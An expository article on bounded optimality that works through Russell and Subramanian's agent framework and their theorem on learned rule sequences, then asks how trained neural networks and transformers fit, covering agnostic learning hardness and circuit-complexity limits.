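# Machine learning as approximate search for bounded-optimal agents

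## Bounded optimality and trained networks

A computer program that perceives and acts is bounded-optimal when no other program that runs on the same machine would do better, on average, in the same range of environments. The idea took shape in artificial intelligence research in the 1980s and early 1990s. It applies naturally to neural networks because training a network amounts to searching a huge set of possible programs for a good one. It is hard to tell whether that search ends near the best program in the set, partly because "best" and "near" are hard to define exactly.

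Under the older standard of perfect rationality, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given what the agent has perceived. But working out the best action takes time. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the pedestrian clear is not much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. The economist Herbert Simon made such limits a subject of study under the name of bounded rationality, and worked mostly on agents that stop deliberating once they have an option that is good enough. This left open the question of what the best possible design for a limited agent would be. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and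 Devika Subramanian gave a formal answer in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

### Agents, programs and machines

Their framework separates what an agent does from the mechanism that does it. The *agent function* is a mapping from everything perceived so far to an action:

$$f : \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

Here $\mathbf{O}^t$ is the set of possible percept sequences up to time $t$, and $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of actions. In chess, the percepts include the opponent's moves and the state of the clock. The action at a given instant may be a move, or nothing if the player is still thinking, and the agent function includes those moments of inaction.

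Something physical has to produce the actions. The *machine* $M$, also called the architecture, is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes the *agent program* $l$, the program's current internal state and the latest percept, executes the finite number of instructions that fit into the step, and puts out a new internal state and an action. The set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of all programs that the machine can run is the *program space*. A program $l$ running on $M$ produces one particular agent function, written $\text{Agent}(l, M)$, and an agent function is *feasible* for $M$ if some program produces it:

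$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{ f \mid f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \}$$

Feasibility is a much stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible only if some program returns that output on time. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game would make the optimal move if it had enough time. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take $10^{50}$ times too long, in which case the agent function it actually produces is that of a player who makes no move before time runs out.

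### The best program for a machine

To rank agents one needs a score. The designer supplies a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each history that the environment might go through. Running program $l$ on machine $M$ in an environment $E$ generates one such history, and its utility is the program's value there, $V(l, M, E)$. Designers rarely know which environment the agent will meet, so they work with a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments and a probability $p(E)$ for each. With the environments numbered $E_1$, $E_2$ and so on, the value of the program is then an expectation:

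$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = p(E_1)\, V(l, M, E_1) + p(E_2)\, V(l, M, E_2) + \cdots$$

Perfect rationality and bounded optimality both maximize this quantity. They differ in what the maximum ranges over:

$$V(f_{\text{opt}}, \mathbf{E}) \geq V(f, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every agent function } f$$

$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) \geq V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for every program } l \text{ in } \mathcal{L}_M$$

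The function $f_{\text{opt}}$ is the best of all agent functions, regardless of the machine, and often no program on $M$ can produce it. The program $l_{\text{opt}}$ is the best program that $M$ can run.

Chess shows why $l_{\text{opt}}$ must exist. Suppose the environments are tournament games against human grandmasters, the utility is points scored, and the machine is a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory. Eight megabytes is $2^{26}$ bits, so there are $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Because this set is finite, at least one program in it has the best expected score under tournament conditions. Nobody knows which one, and Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce" its identity. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, allows that a small class of programs may tie for best. Russell and Peter Norvig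 make the same point with some irony in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their textbook. They write that a computer with $k$ bits of storage has exactly $2^k$ agent programs, and that finding the best one only requires listing and testing them all, which might not be practical for large $k$.

Bounded optimality is a property of a whole program. Russell even says that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, since one would be asking what to do when it is impossible to calculate what to do. A bounded-optimal chess program will lose some games and may play moves that a slower analysis would show to be blunders. It is still bounded-optimal if no program that avoids those blunders does better overall. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good had tried to focus on single decisions by asking for the best deliberation before each one, taking into account the resources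 that deliberating uses. But choosing the best deliberation is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem.

The best program depends on how often each environment occurs. For example, program A might average 0.9 points a game against aggressive opponents and 0.2 against cautious ones, while program B averages 0.7 against both. If 80 percent of opponents are aggressive, A's expected score is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$, which is higher than B's. If the two kinds of opponent are equally common, A's expected score is 0.55 and B is better, even though the programs and the machine are the same.

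Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside both the agent and the environment, where it defines the problem that the designer has to solve. Some agents represent it explicitly and use that representation to choose actions, but the definition of bounded optimality does not require this. A table of responses could be bounded-optimal on a machine with room for the table. The lack of an explicit goal in a program is therefore no evidence against bounded optimality, and a high score does not show that the program contains a copy of the utility function.

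### Training as a search for a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Inputs pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by *weights*, which make up most of the parameters, then adds up the products and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative results with zero. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. In a language model, the input is a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a forward pass produces a probability for every token that might come next.

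Training sets the parameters by lowering the *loss*, a number that is high when the output is bad. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. This loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it.

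A network with one parameter $w$ is enough to show the arithmetic. Its output is $wx$, $w$ starts at 1, and the training example is $x = 2$ with the correct answer 6. The output is therefore 2, and the squared-error loss is $(2 - 6)^2 = 16$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $2(wx - 6)x = -16$, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, $w$ moves to $1 + 0.05 \times 16 = 1.8$, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a large network follows the same procedure, but adjusts billions of parameters at once and uses batches of examples.

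Training computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, a language model's forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token, and computing the gradients takes about four more. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens therefore takes roughly $6 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

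In bounded-optimality terms, the machine is the hardware and code that carry out the forward pass, and a program is a setting of the parameters. The line between machine and program can be drawn elsewhere, and the choice matters. A billion parameters of 16 bits each have $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. As with the chess computer, the set is finite, so a best setting exists. Testing them all is infeasible, so training uses gradient descent, which visits a tiny fraction of them, each a small step from the last.

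Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, make a similar translation for supervised learning. Their perfectly rational predictor picks the output with the lowest expected loss for each input separately, but it may lie outside the set of functions the learner can represent. Their rough counterpart to $l_{\text{opt}}$ is the function inside that set with the lowest expected loss overall, even if it is wrong on particular inputs. They call the fit loose because the limit here is on what the learner can express, whereas Russell and Subramanian were concerned with what a machine can compute in time. The difference is small for a network of fixed size, because a forward pass takes about the same number of operations whatever the parameters are, so if one setting is fast enough, all of them are. The difference is larger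 for models that write out intermediate steps before answering, because their parameters also affect how long the computation runs.

The definition of $l_{\text{opt}}$ depends on the machine's speed and memory, which determine which programs can run. The computation and data available for training limit the search for a program, but they don't affect which program is best. It is therefore an open question whether training a network finds a program that performs nearly as well as $l_{\text{opt}}$. Russell and Subramanian proved that a suitable learning procedure can do this for a simple class of machines. Gradient descent on a large network is a different procedure on a different machine, so separate evidence is needed to show that it can too.

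It is also easy to confuse the optimality of a program with the optimality of the procedure that found it. Hüllermeier and colleagues treat the learner as an agent in its own right, whose action is to choose a predictor. A learner might make the best possible use of a small data set and still return a program far below $l_{\text{opt}}$, because the data did not contain enough information to find a better one.

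### What a judge has to settle

The statement that a trained network is approximately bounded-optimal is incomplete until someone has settled the following:

- What is the machine? A network may be close to the best setting of its own parameters and yet far from the best program for the processor it runs on, which could run networks of other designs. Hüllermeier and colleagues observe that standard machine learning rarely makes its computational limits strict or explicit, so a judge may have to reconstruct them.
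- Which environments count, and how probable is each? For a language model they might be passages drawn from the training text, or the requests that users send.
- What is the performance measure? The training loss is one candidate, but the designer may care about problems solved or games won, and the ranking of two programs can flip between one measure and another.
- How large is the *shortfall*, the difference $V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$?
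- Does the verdict hold anywhere else? Programs A and B changed places when the mix of opponents changed, and a network that is near the best for its training data has no automatic claim to be near the best for other data.

The word "approximately" means something only if the size of the performance gap is stated, because every program is within some distance of the best one. A chess program that falls short by 0.05 points per game scores five points fewer over a hundred games, which would decide most matches. If a language model's loss is 0.1 higher than the best program's, the best program would give the actual next token about a tenth more probability, taking a geometric average over tokens, and whether that gap is small depends on what the model is for.

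Russell and Subramanian also offer a way to state closeness in terms of hardware, under the name of asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program $l$ qualifies if there is some factor $k$ such that $l$, on a machine $k$ times faster or with $k$ times the memory, does at least as well as any program $l'$ does on the original machine:

$$V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \geq V(l', M, \mathbf{E}) \quad \text{for all } l'$$

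They would be happy with such a program unless $k$ were enormous, so this version also needs a numerical limit on $k$. It suits programs that can use extra speed to make better decisions. A network whose forward pass already finishes in time gives the same answers on a faster processor, so the plain difference in $V$ is a more useful measure for that kind of program.

Nobody knows $l_{\text{opt}}$ for a large network, so the shortfall cannot be calculated directly, but it can be bounded. If another program for the same machine scores 0.03 higher than the trained one, the shortfall is at least 0.03. If the trained program scores 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1, the shortfall is at most 0.03. This upper bound is loose when every feasible program scores well below the top of the scale. Failing to find a better program does not show that none exists, so a useful upper bound in these cases requires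 an argument about the whole program space.

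## Russell and Subramanian's theorem on learned agents

A whole program space is easier to reason about when the machine can run only very simple programs. According to Russell, the way to make progress on bounded optimality is to start by solving the problem for restricted machines in restricted environments. The machine in Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper only runs a fixed list of decision procedures until time runs out. They show how to compute the best list when the builder knows how good each procedure is. Their Theorem 7 bounds the shortfall when a learning algorithm has to supply the procedures and estimate how good they are.

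### A machine that runs rules in sequence

The agent works in separate episodes. Each episode starts in a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution and ends when the agent acts. A decision procedure, or *rule*, takes the first percept of the episode and recommends an action. The builder needs to know only a rule's run time $t_i$ and its quality $q_i$, which is the expected reward from taking the action it recommends. A rule can be a neural network. If a network's run time is proportional to its size, the largest network that fits on the machine has the longest run time.

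An agent program is a sequence of rules, which the machine runs in order on the same input. When a signal marks the deadline, or when the sequence is complete, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule that has finished. If the builder knows the deadline in advance, the best program is the single best rule that finishes in time. If the deadline is random, it can help to run a quick rule first, so that the machine has an action to take if time runs out before a slower rule finishes.

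Let $P_d(t)$ be the probability that the deadline has come by time $t$, $T_i$ the total run time of the first $i$ rules, and $Q_i$ the best quality among those rules. The value of a sequence $s$ of $m$ rules is

$$V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i) \right] Q_i$$

with $P_d(T_{m+1})$ set to 1. Each bracket is the probability that the deadline falls after rule $i$ has finished and before the next rule has.

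The paper's example has three rules. Rule $r_1$ has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, $r_2$ has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and $r_3$ has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. A program that runs $r_1$ and then $r_2$ has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 until 7 seconds, and an answer of quality 0.5 after that. Its value is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. No sequence of these rules does better, although $r_2$ alone does equally well. Adding $r_3$ at the end changes nothing, because it would finish at 14 seconds, past the last possible deadline. Running $r_3$ alone gives only $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, even though $r_3$ has the highest quality.

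With more rules, the builder needs a systematic way to find the best sequence. Some optimal sequence always runs its rules in order of increasing quality, because a worse rule that follows a better one only takes up time. For 40 rules this still leaves $2^{40}$ candidates, about a trillion. Russell and Subramanian therefore use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller ones. The entry $S(i,t)$ is the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule $i$ at time $t$:

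$$S(i,t) = \max_{k < i} \left[ S(k, t - t_i) + (q_i - q_k)(1 - P_d(t)) \right]$$

The last term is the improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the deadline has not yet come. In the example, $r_1$ finishes at 2 seconds and contributes $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Rule $r_2$ finishes at 7 seconds and adds $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, so the total is again 0.25. The number of steps grows with the total run time of the rules multiplied by the square of the number of rules. This product is about 1.3 million for 40 rules with run times from 1 to 40.

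### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The deadline for sorting each letter is the arrival of the next one. A real sorter of the time used a single neural network on a chip, and they wanted to know whether a sequence of networks would do better.

They assumed that a network running for $t$ seconds reads the code correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59 percent after one second and 93 percent after three. The builder could choose from 40 such networks and a rule that instantly sends the letter to the reject bin. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was ahead by about 7 percent without using extra computational resources. A short network that runs first leaves a usable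 answer if the next letter comes early, so the sorter rejects fewer letters. When they made the gaps between letters more variable while keeping the average at 20 seconds, the sequence performed as well as before and its lead over the single network grew.

So even the best single network can fall substantially short on a machine that could run several. But the simulation did not test learning, because every network's accuracy came from a formula the builder knew.

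### Learning the rules

In Section 5 of the paper, the builder no longer has that knowledge. Instead, a learning algorithm observes training episodes and the utility obtained in each. For every run time from 1 up to the machine's limit, it produces one rule and an estimate of that rule's quality. One rule per run time is enough, since a program never needs the worse of two rules that take equally long. The builder then arranges the learned rules as before, using the estimated qualities.

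The resulting agent can fall short of $l_{\text{opt}}$ for two reasons. A learned rule may be worse than the best possible rule with the same run time. Or the builder may choose a poor sequence because some estimates are wrong, even if all the rules are as good as possible.

To limit the loss from poor rules, Russell and Subramanian rely on *agnostic learning*. Earlier learning theory mostly assumed that some function in a known class had produced the correct answers, so that a learner could hope to recover it. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, drop this assumption. They compare the learner with the best function in a chosen "touchstone" class, however bad that function is. A class $\mathcal{T}$ is agnostically learnable if, for any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, an algorithm can draw a limited number of examples and return a function $h$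 that satisfies

$$\text{expected loss of } h \;\leq\; \text{lowest expected loss in } \mathcal{T} + \epsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The number of examples may grow only polynomially as $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ shrink, and for *efficient* learning the same goes for the running time. If the best two-second rule for reading zip codes is right 60 percent of the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the learner has to find a two-second rule that is right at least 55 percent of the time.

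One way to do this is to draw a large sample and pick the function with the lowest loss on it. As Kearns and colleagues explain, this works if the sample is large enough for the measured loss of every candidate function to be close to its true loss. It also requires an algorithm that can find the function with the lowest measured loss.

Estimating the quality of a rule, once the learner has found it, is much simpler. The builder can run the rule on fresh episodes and average the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound known as Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of episodes that keeps the error within $\epsilon_q$ with probability at least $1 - \delta_q$:

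$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta_q)}{2\epsilon_q^2}$$

An error of at most 0.05, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, takes about 1,520 episodes.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 7 combines the two kinds of error. Suppose the machine runs sequences of rules from an agnostically learnable language. Then the builder can produce a program $l$ that satisfies

$$\text{shortfall of } l \;\leq\; \epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$$

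If $l_{\text{opt}}$ has $m$ rules, this limit holds with probability greater than $1 - m(\delta + \delta_q)$. The result covers fixed deadlines, random deadlines and a fixed loss of utility per unit of time.

The proof compares $l_{\text{opt}}$, the program $l$ that the builder chooses, and an intermediate program $s$. The program $s$ is $l_{\text{opt}}$ with each rule replaced by the learned rule that has the same run time. $\hat V$ is the value that the builder calculates from its estimates, and $V$ is the true value.

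1. $V(s) \geq V(l_{\text{opt}}) - \epsilon$. The two programs have the same run times, so the brackets in the value formula are the same. Those brackets are probabilities that add up to at most 1. If no quality drops by more than $\epsilon$, the weighted sum cannot drop by more than $\epsilon$ either.
2. $\hat V(s) \geq V(s) - \epsilon_q$. The same reasoning applies to errors in the estimated qualities.
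3. $\hat V(l) \geq \hat V(s)$. The builder chose $l$ because no other sequence had a higher estimated value, and $s$ was one of the sequences it could have chosen.
4. $V(l) \geq \hat V(l) - \epsilon_q$. The estimate for the chosen program may be too high, but by no more than $\epsilon_q$.

Chaining the four inequalities gives $V(l) \geq V(l_{\text{opt}}) - \epsilon - 2\epsilon_q$. The estimation error counts twice because the builder can underrate a good program and overrate a bad one at the same time. Suppose two rules both finish before a fixed deadline and have true qualities of 0.70 and 0.32, but the builder estimates them at 0.50 and 0.52, an error of 0.20 each. The builder picks the worse rule and loses 0.38, close to the limit of $2\epsilon_q = 0.40$.

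The stated probability needs a small correction. The builder compares all $n$ learned rules and may choose one that looks good only because its estimate is too high. All $n$ estimates therefore have to be accurate, and a strict count gives $1 - m\delta - n\delta_q$. With 40 learned rules, three rules in $l_{\text{opt}}$ and $\delta_q = 0.001$, bad estimates can raise the chance of failure by up to 4 percentage points, instead of 0.3. The correction matters little, because raising the number of episodes per rule from 1,520 to about 1,980 would make $\delta_q$ ten times smaller.

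The three-rule example shows how the bound compares with an actual loss. Suppose the learned rules are the best possible, so $\epsilon = 0$, but the builder takes the quality of $r_3$ to be 0.9 instead of 0.7.

| Program | True value | Builder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| $r_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $r_3$ | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| $r_1$, then $r_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $r_1$, then $r_3$ | 0.21 | 0.23 |

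The builder runs $r_3$ alone, expects 0.27 and gets 0.21. This is 0.04 less than the best program would get, while the theorem allows a loss of up to $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. Most of the gap between the actual loss and the bound comes from the deadline. Rule $r_3$ finishes in time in only 30 percent of episodes, so an error of 0.2 in its estimated quality changes the program's estimated value by only 0.06. The builder would have chosen the best program if its estimate of $r_3$'s quality had stayed below about 0.83. Someone who knows the deadline distribution can therefore often derive a much tighter bound than the theorem's.

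### How far the assumptions reach

In Theorem 7, $l_{\text{opt}}$ is the best fixed sequence of rules from one language. The comparison excludes programs that pick different rules for different letters or feed the result of one rule into another. Russell and Subramanian list interdependent rules as future work. Today's cascades are similar to their sequences, in that a system tries one language model after another and decides after each answer whether to continue. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) derives optimal strategies for cascades from estimates of cost and quality. These estimates can differ from query to query, and the system can revise them after seeing an answer. Cascading helps only if the revised estimate is significantly better than the one made beforehand, so accurate quality estimates matter at least as much for cascades as $\epsilon_q$ does in the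 theorem.

The requirement that the language be agnostically learnable is strong. Even conjunctions, which are rules that answer yes when each feature on some list has the required value, fail to meet it unless fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check (RP = NP). Kearns and colleagues prove that, without such algorithms, no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly best conjunction. This holds even if the learner knows the exact formula that produced the correct answers, so the difficulty is in the optimization rather than in discovering anything about the data. Kearns and colleagues also prove positive results, for example for functions of one variable made up of a limited number of polynomial pieces. Russell and Subramanian therefore claim only that some languages meet the requirement.

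Agnostic learning makes no assumption about where the correct answers come from, but it still assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. The guarantee for a mail sorter trained on typed business letters doesn't cover handwritten holiday cards. Russell and Subramanian call the requirement of an unchanging distribution too restrictive, and add that an agent's learning may change which episodes it meets later. The episodic setting also rules out actions whose rewards come only in later episodes.

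The builder also has to know the run times and the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian expected that the builder could estimate these from training episodes too and get similar bounds, but they did not carry this out. They do have a method for an unknown deadline distribution, but it needs a faster machine. Their *universal program* runs the best programs for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in sequence. With the three rules above, it does nothing, then runs $r_1$ twice, then $r_3$. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, $r_1$ followed by $r_2$ takes 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5. The universal program's answer is never worse and is better most of the time, so it does at least as well under any deadline distribution, as long as a signal announces the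 deadline when it comes.

### Builders outside the agent and learning inside it

Theorem 7 does not count the resources used for learning, because the learning algorithm and the sequence builder work *offline*, before the agent goes into service. They can use any amount of time and memory, since the limits of the machine $M$ apply only to the finished program. In *online* construction, the agent does the learning itself, so the learning code has to fit on the machine with the rest of the program. It also takes time away from other decisions, and its mistakes reduce utility.

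Suppose an agent in service on the three-rule machine has to learn the quality of $r_3$ by running it alone. It sees the result only when $r_3$ finishes before the deadline, which happens in 30 percent of episodes, so it needs about 5,070 episodes to get 1,520 observations. It loses an average of 0.04 units of utility per episode compared with the best program. The total loss is about 200 units, which the bound does not include.

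Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, argues that bounded optimality has "shifted the burden of rationality to the designer", and that the burden remains. An agent that learns as it acts has no offline model to practise on, so Das would judge it by the utility it collects while learning, counting what it loses by exploring. Most analysis of reinforcement learning had looked instead at how good the agent eventually becomes. Das also thinks that designers will rarely be able to prove a program bounded-optimal for a complex task, and proposes comparing agents with the best known program instead. This is practical, but it gives only a lower bound on how far an agent falls short of bounded optimality.

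Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that their learner is external to the agent. If the learner is part of the agent and the program is too small, they say, there may be no stable best configuration, and the agent will have to keep rewriting itself. This problem comes up again with networks that learn during use.

### What carries over to neural networks

Several of the theorem's assumptions hold for a network of fixed size that engineers train once and then use without further changes. The number of parameter settings is finite, the run time of a forward pass is known, and training takes place outside the agent. Stationarity holds only as long as the inputs the network receives in use come from the training distribution.

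The difficulty is learnability. A single network has one run time and one rule, so the builder has nothing to arrange. Theorem 7 then reduces to its own premise, that if training finds parameters within $\epsilon$ of the best, the shortfall is at most $\epsilon$. The theorem does not establish whether training finds such parameters, which is what a judge needs to know.

A finite program space is not enough either. For a billion 16-bit parameters and a loss between 0 and 1, the standard counting argument requires about two trillion independent examples to show that the parameter setting with the lowest loss on the sample is very likely to be within 0.1 of the best overall. The learner must still find that setting.

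There is evidence that this is hard in the worst case. A *halfspace* is one of the simplest networks, a single unit that checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), agnostic learning is computationally hard even for halfspaces with Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs. The result assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, is sufficiently hard. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) show under cryptographic assumptions that networks with one layer between input and output are also hard to learn from Gaussian inputs.

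Such results apply to every fast algorithm, including gradient descent, but only for the networks in the class that are hardest to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, discusses a similar result that makes no assumptions about the data, and cautions that it does not show that practical networks are unlearnable. Ordinary images and text may be much easier to learn from than the cases in the proofs.

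Russell and Subramanian call Theorem 7 "mainly intended as an illustration", meant to show that learning can lead to a bounded-optimal program at all. Later writers have extended the idea to deep learning, but this extension is still a hypothesis. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that deep learning succeeds because it is a tractable search for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes networks that become learning algorithms themselves through training. Researchers can limit the size of such a network to see what kind of learner emerges under tight resources. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) reports that language models adapt how much they compute to the demands of the task, and suggests that a sensible use of resources may emerge from large-scale training under constraints.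 We would expect a program near $l_{\text{opt}}$ to behave this way, but a program with a large shortfall could too.

*Bounds of Bounded Optimality* (2023) questions a more basic assumption of the framework, that the machine is fixed. It argues that some of an agent's limits may not be fixed, and that one role of cognition is to change them. For instance, a person who practises mental arithmetic until it becomes automatic has more attention left for other things. It is unclear whether the practice has improved the program or the machine, and $l_{\text{opt}}$ has no definite meaning until someone decides which.

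## Deciding what is the machine and what is the program

A network that plays chess depends on more than its weights. An architecture fixes how the weights combine, some code turns the network's output into a move, and a chip runs all of it. Whoever judges the network has to decide which of these belong to the machine, and $l_{\text{opt}}$ changes with the decision. There are four main ways to draw the line:

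| Machine | Program | Reason to draw the line here |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | Weights | Training changes only the weights |
| Chip | Architecture and weights | Engineers could have put a different network, or no network, on the same chip |
| Architecture, plus the loop that generates tokens, with its context memory and tools | Weights | This is the system that people actually use |
| Chip, plus a limit on training computation | Whatever training can find within the limit | Someone has to pay for the search too |

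Every network of a given architecture is also a program for the chip it runs on. The best program for the chip is therefore at least as good as the best setting of the weights, and the shortfall on the chip splits into two parts:

$$V(l_{\text{chip}}) - V(l) = \big[V(l_{\text{chip}}) - V(l_{\text{arch}})\big] + \big[V(l_{\text{arch}}) - V(l)\big]$$

Here $l$ is the trained network, $l_{\text{arch}}$ is the best network with the same architecture, and $l_{\text{chip}}$ is the best program of any kind for the chip. Better training can reduce only the second bracket. Suppose a chess network averages 0.60 points a game, the best weights for its architecture would average 0.62, and the best program for the chip would average 0.90. The trained network falls short by 0.02 if we treat the architecture as the machine, and by 0.30 if we treat the chip as the machine. If the machine can run only the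 trained network, that network is bounded-optimal by definition.

### Counting programs when the architecture is fixed

If each of $N$ parameters has $b$ bits, each can take $2^b$ values, and the number of settings is

$$(2^b)^N = 2^{Nb}$$

The number of settings is an upper limit on the number of different agent functions, because many settings compute the same function. A network with 1,000 inputs, one layer of 1,000 units and a single output has about a million weights, so at 16 bits each there are about $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Rearranging the units, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged. There are $1000!$ ways to do this, or about $2^{8{,}529}$, so counting the rearrangements as one setting lowers the exponent of 16 million by only about 8,529. Some settings have many more equivalents. If the weight from a unit to the output is zero, that unit's 1,000 incoming weights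 can take any of $2^{16{,}000}$ combinations without changing the output.

These numbers are large, but the number of possible functions is much larger. An input of 34 bits, about four characters of text, has $2^{34}$ possible values, or roughly 17.2 billion. There are therefore $2^{17.2 \text{ billion}}$ functions that assign a yes or a no to each value. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has only $2^{16 \text{ billion}}$ settings, so it cannot represent most of these functions, however well it is trained.

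A forward pass of an ordinary dense network takes about the same time whatever the weights, so choosing the weights doesn't involve the trade-off between speed and quality that the builder faced in Theorem 7. Instead, the network's depth (its number of layers) limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, its width limits how much information passes from one layer to the next, and the memory for weights limits how much it can store.

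### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different tokens, and a small network then processes the result at each position. A layer handles all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this design can compute. Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which consist of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class $\mathsf{AC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input size. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of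 their inputs are 1, a function that no $\mathsf{AC}^0$ circuit can compute.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$ if its numbers have a fixed number of bits, and only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each operation with a small group of gates, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. Averaging over many tokens is the step that needs majority gates. If the width can grow polynomially with the input length, each kind of transformer can solve every problem in its class.

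Most theorists believe that many problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it. A transformer can exceed the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ limit by writing intermediate tokens, which it then reads as part of its input. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the following results for numbers whose precision grows logarithmically. Some of them assume a simplified form of attention.

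| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $n$ | Only problems solvable in about $n^2$ steps |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is a standard mathematical model of a computer, with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. The transformer has no tape, so at each step it writes a token that records the symbol written and the direction the head moved. Suppose the head writes *a* on square 0 and moves right, writes *b* on square 1 and moves right, then writes *c* on square 2 and moves left. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves, $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, finds the token from the last time the head was on square 1, and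 reads *b* from it.

Real networks use numbers of fixed precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which the weights take only three values. About $t$ tokens are still enough for $t$ steps, but the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of $t$, because the network finds the right earlier token by repeatedly halving the range it searches. For a million steps, each search would take about 20 halvings.

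These theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length, but a chess position always has 64 squares, so in principle a shallow network could store the best move for every position if it had far more memory than is practical. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on school mathematics problems, in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent when it wrote out its steps and 5.2 percent when it had been trained to answer directly. That result fits the theory, although direct answers may also be harder to learn.

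### When the loop is part of the machine

When the machine includes the loop that generates tokens, a program can answer quickly or take more steps, so time is again a trade-off. Context memory also limits the program. A window of 256,000 tokens holds at most 256,000 steps of the Turing machine simulation, so the result for unlimited tokens never fully applies to a real system.

Engineers can also add steps without adding tokens, by passing the data through the same layers several times. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that intermediate tokens allow, in the same number of rounds. Adding this loop creates a new machine if the architecture counts as the machine, but only another program if the chip does.

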